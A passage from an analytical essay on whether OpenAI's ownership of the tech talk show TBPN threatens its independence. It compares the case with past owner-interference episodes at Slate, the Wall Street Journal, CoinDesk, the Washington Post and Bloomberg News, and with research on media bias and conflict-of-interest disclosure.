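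Kinsley may well have been telling the truth, but readers had no way to tell whether he sincerely disagreed with Bork or found it comfortable to disagree with his employer's opponent. TBPN's hosts put their viewers in the same position when they questioned Musk's case in May. Slate handled the conflict of interest well in two respects. Kinsley disclosed it in the original article, and the magazine published Bork's reply.

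Opinions of Slate's overall coverage differed. Guensburg and Harvey (1999), in *Slate*, called its reports on the trial "evenhanded". eWEEK's *Slate Survives by Sticking to Its Staple* (2001) found too little evidence to say that Microsoft had controlled the magazine, but told readers not to expect hard-hitting coverage of the company. A search for "Microsoft" on Slate's site had returned 1,185 results, most of which seemed to be readers' letters. Both judgements could be right if Slate covered the trial fairly but seldom looked for other bad news about its owner. The eWEEK columnist also admitted that he had probably written even less about his own employer, the publisher Ziff Davis.

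In *Michael Kinsley*, a 2013 interview for Riptide's oral history of digital journalism, Kinsley said Microsoft had given him "almost total" freedom at Slate. At a reunion of the magazine's editors that Slate (2016) published, he said Microsoft's managers had complained "but they never did anything about it". His successor, Jacob Weisberg, thought they held back because Kinsley had persuaded Bill Gates that a magazine would lose all its credibility if Microsoft interfered even once. Lehane makes almost exactly the same argument for leaving TBPN alone, and it seems to have worked at Slate for eight years.

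Kinsley also had a strong bargaining position. He nearly left for the New Yorker in 1998, and said his sources told him Microsoft would have closed Slate if he had gone. It's hard for an owner that wants to keep a magazine to bully an irreplaceable editor, and OpenAI probably needs Coogan and Hays at least as much as Microsoft needed Kinsley. Kinsley isn't a neutral source, though, because he received Microsoft stock options and later married a Microsoft executive who had been his boss for a while.

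### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, in 2007 for about $5 billion. News Corp owned newspapers, television networks and a film studio, all of which the Journal covered. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, would sell only if News Corp accepted a special committee to protect the paper's independence.

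The published terms were far more detailed than Simo's three sentences. Roush (2007) reported in *WSJ posts editorial agreement between Dow Jones and News Corp* that the Journal put them on its website during the sale negotiations. The top editors would control hiring and spending within their budgets. The committee's five members, who included a former head of the Associated Press, each received $100,000 a year. *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2008) quotes the clause giving the committee a veto over appointing and removing three top editors. The veto also covered any change to an editor's pay, duties or location big enough to count as "constructive termination", which means making a job so much worse that resigning amounts to being fired.

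The agreement also dealt with the problem that a subsidiary can't realistically sue its parent. The version News Corp filed with the US securities regulator lists the committee as a party to the contract, alongside News Corp and Dow Jones, and has separate sections on arbitration and on modifying the terms. The committee could also hire its own lawyers and investigators.

News Corp got around the veto within months. In December 2007 it installed Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times of London, as publisher, above the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli. Brauchli resigned in April 2008, after less than a year in the job, telling staff that "the new owners should have an editor of their own choosing". He became an adviser to News Corp. The company said in its press release, which Talking Biz News reproduced, that the committee had met Brauchli before the announcement, but by the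 time they met he had already agreed to go.

The committee protested that News Corp had "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, according to Newswatch's *WSJ editor's resignation process flawed* (2008). It concluded that editorial integrity hadn't been an issue but that the resignation process was "unacceptable", WARC reported. Les Hinton, the chief executive of Dow Jones, apologised, and the committee approved Thomson as Brauchli's successor.

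According to a second article in CJR, the loophole was that the agreement did not explicitly cover an editor who resigned voluntarily, in return for money, after the owner had taken away much of his job. The first article argued that the committee could have acted anyway, because its duty was to the newspaper and its readers, whatever Brauchli had accepted for himself. During the negotiations, Murdoch had said he couldn't spend $5 billion of his shareholders' money "and not be able to run the business", as Fortune's *Inside the Wall Street Journal's editorial shuffle* (2008) recalled.

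This case is a reason to doubt that an outside trustee would protect TBPN's independence. If OpenAI wanted to replace Hays as host, it could offer him a generous payment and a pleasant advisory job. If he accepted, a veto over dismissals wouldn't help unless it also covered departures of that kind.

On the other hand, although News Corp replaced an editor, none of these accounts reports that it killed a story. Brauchli said the new management had "scrupulously" avoided imposing its political or business views, but he had a new advisory job at News Corp and so had reason to be polite. Better evidence is that the Journal was still willing to embarrass its owner that week. Its own website reported the committee's complaint that the company had pressured him to resign, as Adweek's *Dow Jones Committee Condemns News Corp. Handling of Brauchli Resignation* pointed out.

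Murdoch had already used a similar structure, and the Bancrofts could have known about its reported failure before they signed. International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* noted that News Corp had set up comparable safeguards at The Times of London, and that Harold Evans, a former editor there, said they had failed to keep Murdoch out of editorial affairs.

### An article about a banana

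In November 2022 CoinDesk, which covers the cryptocurrency industry, published a suspicious balance sheet from the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also ran the crypto exchange FTX. The report helped expose a huge fraud, and the crash that followed badly damaged CoinDesk's owner, Digital Currency Group. A year later Digital Currency Group sold CoinDesk to Bullish, an exchange whose competitors and customers CoinDesk wrote about. *Bullish paid close to $75 million to acquire CoinDesk* (Schwartz, 2024) reported a price far below the "low hundreds of millions" that the Financial Times gave for TBPN.

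Bullish's promises sounded much like OpenAI's. Bullish (2023) announced that CoinDesk would operate as an independent subsidiary under its existing managers. Blockworks, another crypto news site, reported that an editorial committee would "ensure journalistic independence", and quoted Bullish's chief executive, Tom Farley, expressing "unwavering support" for it. Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, chaired the committee. But Bullish never appointed any other members, and in June 2024 Murray took a demanding second job as executive editor of the Washington Post.

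A fairly trivial article tested the committee. Justin Sun, the billionaire founder of the Tron blockchain, had paid $6.2 million for an artwork consisting of a banana, which he then ate. CoinDesk covered this in "I Watched Justin Sun Eat the World's Most Expensive Banana. I Don't Get It," which also mentioned that US regulators had charged Sun with fraud. Tron was a major sponsor of CoinDesk's conferences. According to *Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk's new owners to remove banana article* (Schwartz, 2024), Sun's team complained about the article's tone, and Bullish demanded that the editors take it down.

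At a newsroom meeting, CoinDesk's journalists asked Farley to restore the article with an editor's note. Murray resigned on 16 December. *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that Bullish dismissed three senior editors on 20 December, including the editor-in-chief, Kevin Reynolds. Schwartz's articles rely on unnamed sources, and Farley didn't answer his questions. Bullish may have had other reasons for the dismissals, but the timing would have looked bad to any editor who remained.

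Bullish, CoinDesk's owner, removed an article over a joke about a banana, as a favour to an angry sponsor who had phoned. This happened on an ordinary day, not in the kind of crisis where interference would be expected if owners simply weighed the gain from silence against the risk of exposure. Bullish gained very little by removing the article, so it must have thought that exposure was unlikely or would do little harm, unless it didn't consider the risk at all. OpenAI has many more partners than Bullish did, and one of them could complain about a joke on TBPN.

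Bullish also interfered after publication. A manager could do the same at TBPN by asking the team to delete a clip or leave a segment out of the podcast, even though Coogan has said the show can say anything "because we're live." The banana article survived on Yahoo News, which had republished it. Clips that viewers save from TBPN's stream on X might also preserve deleted material, but only the moments somebody found interesting enough to save.

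Like OpenAI, CoinDesk's owner Bullish was preparing to list its shares. A week before Murray's resignation became public, Bullish emailed staff about its plans and asked them to keep the information confidential. The email also went to CoinDesk's journalists, so Bullish was asking its own reporters not to report news about the industry they covered. Coogan and Hays could easily receive a similar email from OpenAI.

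### Bezos and the Washington Post

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million. Amazon sells computing services to the US government, and Blue Origin, his space company, competes for government contracts. As a safeguard, he promised in a public letter to the staff that the paper would serve its readers and not its owner's private interests, but he set up no outside committee.

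The promise seems to have held for a long time in news coverage of Amazon. The Post routinely disclosed Bezos's ownership in stories about the company. In 2021 its reporters used federal safety data to show that Amazon's warehouses had higher rates of serious injury than other companies'. Martin Baron, who edited the paper until that year, has said repeatedly that Bezos didn't interfere in its journalism. As with Kinsley, this is an editor's account of his own independence, but anyone can read the warehouse investigation.

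Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, has intervened in its opinion pages. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, the Post announced that it would not endorse a candidate, although its editorial writers had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. The Post's reporters wrote that Bezos had made the decision. He defended it in the paper as a way to rebuild trust in the media, and denied that his business interests had played any part. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets, and would leave opposing views on those subjects to other publications. David Shipley, the opinion editor, resigned.

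Between these two decisions, the cartoonist Ann Telnaes resigned after the Post refused to publish her drawing of Bezos and other technology billionaires offering bags of cash to a statue of Donald Trump. Post Alley treats the refusal as part of Bezos's growing editorial control, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Shipley said he rejected the cartoon because the Post had just run a column on the subject and had another on the way. That may be true, but an editor who wanted to spare his owner embarrassment could have given the same explanation.

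American newspaper owners have long decided whom their papers endorse, so Bezos did nothing unusual by that tradition in 2024 or 2025. The tradition depends on keeping news and opinion separate, with different editors for each. TBPN doesn't separate them. Coogan can report a model's test results and give his opinion of them in the same sentence, so if OpenAI ever decided TBPN's opinions, it would also shape its news.

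The Post also shows that an owner's approach to an outlet can change after more than a decade. Bezos's companies had more at stake in Washington in 2024 than they did when he bought the paper in 2013.

### Bloomberg News and its owner's rivals

None of the owners above had a public policy on how their outlets should treat competitors, but Michael Bloomberg's news agency did. Its editor-in-chief explained the policy in a note to staff when Bloomberg entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination in November 2019 (Micklethwait, 2019).

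John Micklethwait wrote that Bloomberg News would continue its tradition of not investigating Michael Bloomberg, his family or his foundation, and would now not investigate his Democratic rivals either. Reporters could still cover the candidates' policies, polls and campaigns, and would tell readers that Bloomberg owned the agency. If another credible outlet published an investigation of a Democratic candidate, Bloomberg News would republish or summarise it. The agency already had a similar rule for business competitors. "We report on but do not investigate Reuters and CNBC", Micklethwait wrote.

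He also suspended the board that wrote the agency's unsigned editorials, because the editorials had reflected Bloomberg's views. Some board members, including Shipley, took leave to join the campaign. Shipley later moved to the Post.

The rationale for the rule was that investigating Elizabeth Warren but not her rival Michael Bloomberg would be unfair. This is true, but investigating both would also have been fair. Bauder and Lerman (2019) covered the policy for the Associated Press in *Bloomberg Running for President Raises Ethics Issues*. The conservative Washington Examiner's *A media outlet is cowering to avoid offending a billionaire* (2019) called it "astonishing" that an organisation with 2,700 journalists would give up original investigations of one party's candidates. A complaint to the FEC, the federal election regulator, alleged that Bloomberg News had abandoned its own guiding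 principles.

The rule, which was an attempt to be fair to Bloomberg's other rivals, also left out Trump, whom Bloomberg wanted to defeat in the general election. The agency would go on investigating Trump's administration as "the government of the day". Micklethwait had a decent argument, since a government has powers that a candidate lacks, and he promised to reconsider if Bloomberg won the nomination. Trump's campaign responded in December by refusing to accredit the agency's reporters for its events. The policy lasted a little over three months, until Bloomberg withdrew in March 2020.

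Suppose TBPN adopted the same rule and went easy on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike. If the hosts would otherwise have aired six damaging stories about OpenAI and one about each of the others, dropping all of them would help OpenAI most. A researcher who compared TBPN's treatment of OpenAI with its treatment of rival labs would find no bias, and would have to compare TBPN with another show to discover the missing stories.

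TBPN would also have to decide which companies counted as rivals. The hosts might treat the American labs gently, as members of the same industry, and be stricter with Chinese ones such as Moonshot. Viewers might never notice this distinction, whereas Bloomberg's rule was written down, so critics could attack it within a day.

### The safeguards compared

The table compares what the owners promised with what happened. "Unknown" means that public accounts don't settle the point.

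| Owner and outlet | Written and public? | Outside overseers? | Protection against dismissal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, MSNBC | Unknown | None known, but NBC was co-owner | Unknown | No confirmed interference |
| Microsoft, Slate | Informal promise, which the editor described to readers | None known | None known | Complaints but no known interference |
| News Corp, Wall Street Journal | Yes, in full | Five-member committee | Yes, for three top editors | Editor resigned under pressure within months |
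| Bullish, CoinDesk | Promise public, detailed terms unknown | One-person committee | Unknown | Article removed, committee chair resigned, three editors dismissed |
| Bezos, Washington Post | Public letter, not a contract | None | None known | No known interference in Amazon coverage, but owner redirected the opinion pages |
| Bloomberg, Bloomberg News | Yes, in a staff note that became public | None | None known | Owner and Democratic rivals exempt from investigation |
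| OpenAI, TBPN | Written, according to OpenAI, but text unpublished | None announced | Unknown | Too early to judge |

Slate had about the weakest formal protection and one of the best results, while the Journal had the strongest protection and lost its editor in the first year. The Bancrofts demanded a committee because they already distrusted Murdoch, and a family selling to a more trusted buyer might not have asked for one. Strong safeguards may therefore be most common where the danger is greatest, so this comparison doesn't show that contracts don't matter.

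The Journal's contract did some good because its terms were public. The Columbia Journalism Review could quote the clause it thought News Corp had evaded, and the committee could get an apology. If OpenAI pushed out one of TBPN's hosts, outsiders could quote only Simo's memo.

CoinDesk's committee shows that safeguards can exist mainly on paper. Before trusting any future TBPN oversight committee, even one announced with a famous name, viewers could ask how many members it has, whether they have time for the work, and what they can veto.

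### From newsrooms to an 11-person show

TBPN differs from these outlets in ways that make some kinds of interference less likely and others easier. It doesn't do investigations, so a ban like Bloomberg's would change little. Its viewers also come for its two founders, Coogan and Hays. News Corp could replace Brauchli and still publish the Journal the next morning, but few people would watch TBPN with different hosts. Coogan and Hays resemble Kinsley, whom Microsoft apparently couldn't replace either.

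Kinsley's position had a drawback that the hosts share. Even if Slate couldn't survive without him, it also needed Microsoft to stay interested. He thought the company eventually decided it had learned all it needed to from owning a magazine. Slate ended up with a newspaper company, which knew how to run it. It isn't obvious who would buy a talk show that had given up its advertising and spent several years inside OpenAI.

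Larger newsrooms have more people who can object. At CoinDesk, journalists confronted the chief executive together, and several people apparently talked to Fortune. TBPN has few staff to organise a protest, and they work for the two hosts, who would have to decide whether to start one. If the hosts accepted a request from OpenAI, a producer who disagreed would have to go over their heads to Lehane or talk to a reporter, and in so small a team everyone would guess who it was.

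None of the other owners announced that their outlet's editors would also help with the owner's marketing, which may be the biggest difference from OpenAI. Kinsley could put up with complaints from Microsoft's managers because running a magazine was separate from their work of selling software. Coogan and Hays, however, may attend the OpenAI meetings where such complaints begin.

The cases also suggest that eight months of OpenAI ownership is too short a period to judge TBPN's independence. News Corp intervened after about four months, but Bullish took about a year and Bezos took eleven years. OpenAI hasn't yet gone through a stock-market listing while owning TBPN, and there is no publicly known serious dispute between the hosts and a manager.

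### Why the known cases are mostly bad ones

Journalists generally don't report it when an owner leaves a newsroom alone. People know about CoinDesk's banana article because Bullish removed it and someone told Fortune. If Farley had ignored Sun's complaint, hardly anyone would know about it, and CoinDesk would not be in the table.

Known cases can greatly overstate how often owners interfere. Suppose 100 companies own outlets that cover them, and 10 of those companies interfere. Reporters discover 8 of the 10, while only 2 of the 90 that don't interfere attract attention. Interference then appears in 8 of the 10 known cases, so a reader would estimate the rate at 80% when it is really 10%.

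But interference can also stay hidden. If 40 of the 100 owners interfered and reporters still discovered only 8, the same 10 cases would be known, but the true rate would be 40%. Famous cases are therefore useful for learning how safeguards fail, but they are almost useless for estimating the failure rate.

An overseer's silence is just as hard to interpret. The Journal's committee said nothing in public from May 2008 until July 2011 (Poynter, 2011). That month Hinton resigned over phone hacking at the British newspapers he used to run for News Corp. The next day the committee announced that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal (Insurance Journal, 2011). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*, two senators replied that they were surprised the Journal's committee seemed to rule out any further investigation,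 given its right to see all the company's records and question its staff. Its three years of silence could mean that the Journal was in good order or that the committee hadn't been looking very hard.

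## What research finds about owners and coverage

Researchers have compared large numbers of articles, reviews and broadcasts from outlets that have a stake in a subject with those from outlets that don't. The results vary a lot. Newspapers whose owners stood to gain from a change in the law covered it differently from other papers, but critics at News Corp and Time Warner outlets showed no favouritism towards films from their owners' studios.

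### Owners with a stake in the story

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on owning television stations, and some newspaper companies stood to gain. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared how those companies' papers covered the change with coverage in papers whose owners had nothing to gain. They found that coverage differed substantially depending on the owners' financial interests. But they compared different newspapers, not the same papers before and after their owners acquired a stake, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their politics.

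In *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, Snider and Page studied another part of the same Act, which gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. They also concluded that owners' interests had affected the news, but warned against generalizing because so much money was at stake. Because both studies concern the same law, together they are weaker evidence than studies of two separate events would be.

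Bias of this kind is hard to prove, and a later version of *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* argues that regulators should accept an "appearance" standard of evidence instead of demanding a "smoking gun." That standard may make sense for rules on media ownership, but it would be a poor way to judge a particular outlet because appearances can be wrong.

DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, found no evidence that outlets owned by News Corp or Time Warner biased their reviews in favor of their owner's films. News Corp owned both the Wall Street Journal and the 20th Century Fox studio, and its outlets did rate Fox films more highly than films by other studios. The researchers suspected that the critics simply liked that sort of film, so they used individual people's ratings on online platforms to match films by taste. With that comparison,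 they could rule out a bias of even one extra star, on a four-star scale, for every thirteen films. They also found no evidence that outlets chose to review their owner's best films and skip the others.

A TBPN viewer could easily draw the same wrong conclusion. If Coogan and Hays praise OpenAI's coding tool more than Google's, they may just like it better, as do many programmers outside OpenAI.

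### What changes after a takeover

Comparing the same outlets before and after a sale avoids some of these problems. On 1 September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large American television station owner with a conservative reputation, completed its purchase of 14 more stations, ten of which produced their own news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) collected transcripts from 743 stations for June to December of that year and used software to sort about 7.4 million short segments by topic. They then compared the stations Sinclair had bought with others in the same markets.

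After Sinclair's purchase, its new stations raised the share of their news devoted to national politics by about 1.7 percentage points, while other stations cut theirs by about 1.3. The 3-point difference is the estimated effect of the new owner, and equals about a quarter of the average station's coverage of national politics. The share devoted to local politics fell by about 1.4 points. The new stations' political language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, enough to take a station from the middle of the range to roughly the most conservative sixth.

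Sinclair may have been saving money as well as pushing its politics, since it can make a national segment once and show it on all its stations. The stations it bought increased their coverage of Trump's scandals about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, and a purely partisan owner would be unlikely to want more coverage of the scandals. The data end only a few months after the purchase.

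Sinclair is not typical of large station owners. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) studied acquisitions by the three largest owners of American stations. Mentions of local places fell by about 10% when Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount when Nexstar bought one, and did not change significantly when Gray did. It is therefore hard to predict how a new owner will change an outlet's coverage without knowing what that owner wants.

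Viewers hardly reacted to any of this. The researchers could rule out a fall in news ratings of more than about 2.7% after Sinclair's purchases. They concluded that such a passive audience puts little pressure on owners to stay out of editorial decisions. This counts against Lehane's argument that OpenAI will not interfere with TBPN because doing so would make the show less effective. But people also watch local news for the weather and sport. Investors who watch TBPN may be less forgiving, since they could lose money by believing a slanted account of an AI company.

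The evidence most relevant to a talk show comes from France. In *Political Bias in the Media*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025) tracked journalists and guests on French television and radio from 2002 to 2020. Thousands of the journalists changed outlets in those years, so the researchers could separate the journalists' influence from their employers'. If a host books mostly left-wing guests at one station and a balanced mix at the next, the stations are probably responsible for the difference. They found that outlets' decisions accounted for three quarters of the differences in political coverage, and that journalists' own preferences played only a minor role.

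Cagé and colleagues also studied what happened after the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ Group in 2015 and changed its editorial direction. By 2019–20, its news channel CNews had increased radical-right guests' share of airtime by nearly 15 percentage points, from 7.4% in 2013–14, according to *Hosting Media Bias* (2022), an earlier version of the study. Many journalists left after the takeover. Those who stayed largely adapted for almost no extra pay, which the researchers attribute to journalists' weak bargaining position in an industry in crisis.

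Coogan and Hays are in a much stronger position because they would be hard to replace. They also owned TBPN until April, so its decisions were their own, and the French comparison between a host and an outlet doesn't show what they would do as employees.

The French research offers a lesson about counting guests. France's media regulator monitored politicians' speaking time but not that of activists and commentators. The University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions* reports that the bias looked larger when the researchers included these people. Counting only the employees of OpenAI and rival labs among TBPN's guests could similarly understate any bias, because an investor with a large stake in OpenAI might defend it as warmly as Altman would.

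Some research finds that owners matter less. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how closely the language of American daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences explained roughly 20% of the variation, and the owner's identity explained far less. A newspaper that depends on its readers has good reason to give them what they like, whoever owns it, but TBPN's income no longer depends much on its viewers. The study's index also measures only partisan slant, so it doesn't show whether newspapers go easy on their owners' businesses.

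### What advertisers get for their money

OpenAI now pays for TBPN as well as owning it, so research on advertisers is also relevant. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2005), Reuter and Zitzewitz studied how three personal finance magazines and two newspapers wrote about mutual funds between 1997 and 2002. Each year, Money magazine published a list of 100 recommended funds. Funds from companies that had spent over $1 million on advertising in Money had a 3.0% chance of making the list, compared with 1.3% for funds from companies that hadn't advertised there.

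Because better funds might advertise more, the researchers controlled for each fund's past returns, fees, size and independent rating, and how much its company spent on advertising elsewhere. An extra $1 million of advertising in Money still raised a fund's chance of a recommendation by about 0.2 percentage points, from a typical 0.5%. At the other two magazines, Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, the same amount roughly doubled a fund's chance of a positive mention in a given month.

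They found no such link at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Fund companies supplied between 15% and 28% of the magazines' advertising revenue but less than 4% of either newspaper's. OpenAI's share of TBPN's income is presumably far above 28%, and will approach 100% if the show finishes winding down its advertising.

The favours were fairly small. The researchers estimated that advertising put eight or nine funds on Money's list that would otherwise have narrowly missed it. These funds later performed about as well as the ones they displaced, so readers lost little. The researchers also found no significant sign that advertisers escaped criticism. They couldn't assign advertising at random, so something they didn't measure might explain the pattern. But companies that had just started advertising in Money were also more likely to appear on its next list.

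In an earlier study of Wine Spectator, Reuter found that advertisers' wines got slightly higher ratings, even though the magazine says its critics taste wines without knowing who made them. About half of the difference came from the magazine's choice of which wines to taste again. TBPN could favour OpenAI in a similar way if its hosts gave their sincere opinion of every OpenAI product they discussed but discussed mainly the good ones.

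*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was stronger for severe recalls and where newspapers competed with online platforms for advertising, but weaker where they competed with one another for readers. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the reduced coverage led to more road deaths.

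### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how easily the audience could notice bias, how much money was at stake, and whether the people making the judgements had their own reputations to lose. The ratings in the table are rough.

| Study | Could the audience notice? | Money at stake | Personal reputations at stake | Bias found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilens and Hertzman, telecommunications law | Hardly | Large | Some | Yes |
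| DellaVigna and Hermle, film reviews | Easily | Small | Strong | No |
| Reuter and Zitzewitz, magazines | Hardly | Moderate | Weak | Yes, but small |
| Reuter and Zitzewitz, newspapers | Hardly | Small | Some | No |
| Beattie and colleagues, car recalls | Hardly | Large | Weak | Yes |
| Cagé and colleagues, French takeover | Easily | Unclear | Strong | Yes |

If a film critic raves about the worst films from her outlet's owner, people will notice, because she signs her reviews and readers can watch the films and look up what other critics thought. The studio will also sell few extra tickets. A magazine that recommends one decent fund in place of another runs almost no risk. The same is true of a newspaper that leaves out a recall, because its readers don't know there was anything to print.

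Two of the findings fit less well with the idea that visibility prevents bias. The newspapers' bias was greater for severe recalls than for minor ones, even though readers are more likely to notice when a paper ignores a severe one. The advertisers' money seems to have outweighed that risk. CNews was biased even though the bias was plain to see and the hosts were well known. Visibility protects an audience only from favours that an owner wants to hide.

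It would also be easy to read too much into the table. With three conditions and only six rows, a person could explain almost any set of results, especially if they already knew the results.

### What this implies for TBPN

Coogan and Hays resemble the film critics when they discuss AI products. Many of their viewers use ChatGPT and Claude at work and can look up independent tests the day a model comes out. If Hays called a mediocre OpenAI model the best in the world, those viewers would soon find out and would remember that he had said it. The research gives little reason to expect inflated reviews of OpenAI's products.

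The research gives more reason to worry about stories and guests that never appear, because viewers don't see what the hosts considered and dropped. If ownership affects the show, the most likely signs are short or missing segments on OpenAI's failures and a slow change in who gets invited. The 14 minutes that TBPN gave the Hugging Face hack are only weak evidence against such an effect, because the story was so big that silence would have been conspicuous. A better test would be how TBPN covers an OpenAI failure that other outlets covered in a paragraph or two.

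TBPN most resembles the newspapers of 1996 when it covers AI regulation. OpenAI could gain or lose a great deal from a new law, the hosts report to its top lobbyist, and few viewers will read the bill. But the hosts already broadly agreed with the industry on regulation, so a change in their coverage would be hard to detect.

The most relevant evidence on coverage of rival labs is an experiment, *Conflict of Interest in Third-Party Reviews*, in which participants reviewed one company's product but might earn money from that company's competitor. Their reports were biased. Coogan and Hays are in much the same position whenever they discuss Claude, although, unlike the participants, they have public careers to protect.

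None of these studies examined a small live show whose hosts had sold it to a company they cover. A magazine's editors can revise their list of funds for weeks, while TBPN's hosts have to react on air to whatever a guest says. They have less time to work out what would please OpenAI, but also less time to notice that they are being unfair. The studies also didn't cover journalists who had a marketing job with the owner, so the research probably understates the risk to TBPN's independence.

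The studies also report averages over many people. Most of the French journalists who stayed adapted to their new owner, but TBPN's two hosts could easily be exceptions. Even an effect as large as Sinclair's could go unnoticed at TBPN for years, because there would be far fewer segments on OpenAI to count than the almost 190,000 segments Martin and McCrain had from the markets where Sinclair bought stations.

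### Does it help to tell the audience?

If some slant is likely, one remedy is for the hosts to remind viewers who owns the show, which they often haven't done. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. The experimental evidence for disclosure is surprisingly poor.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the people they advised knew about this, the advisers exaggerated even more than when the conflict was secret. The researchers thought that disclosure made the advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and that the advisers also did so because they expected their listeners to discount what they said. The listeners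 expected some exaggeration, but they underestimated it so badly that disclosure left them worse off, as *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) explains in a summary of the experiment.

An invented example shows how this could happen on TBPN. Suppose a new OpenAI model deserves 6 out of 10. Without disclosure, the hosts give it a 7 and viewers believe them, so the viewers' opinion is one point too high. With disclosure, the hosts feel free to give it a 9. Viewers subtract a point for bias and settle on 8, which is two points too high.

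Later work is only slightly more encouraging. Cain and his co-authors ran further experiments for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah repeated that research in 2019 and also found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people receiving the advice. Recipients didn't give higher estimates or become less accurate, but they didn't discount the advice more either. These results suggest that a reminder from Coogan might not harm viewers, but it wouldn't do much to protect them.

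A better reason to think the 2005 result exaggerates the danger for TBPN comes from *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which objects that the advisers in that experiment were under no other pressure to be honest. Coogan and Hays face the same viewers every weekday, and anyone who bought a product on their recommendation can find out whether it was any good. This pressure is much weaker for stories they leave out, because viewers can't check a segment that never aired.

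The hosts' conflict of interest has also been public since April. If disclosure makes people feel free to exaggerate, the announcement may already have had that effect, and repeating it on air would add little to it. Repeating it would still inform someone who had seen only a clip. The hosts could also say something more specific, such as "I helped plan this launch," which would give viewers a much better idea of how much to discount what follows than "OpenAI owns this show."
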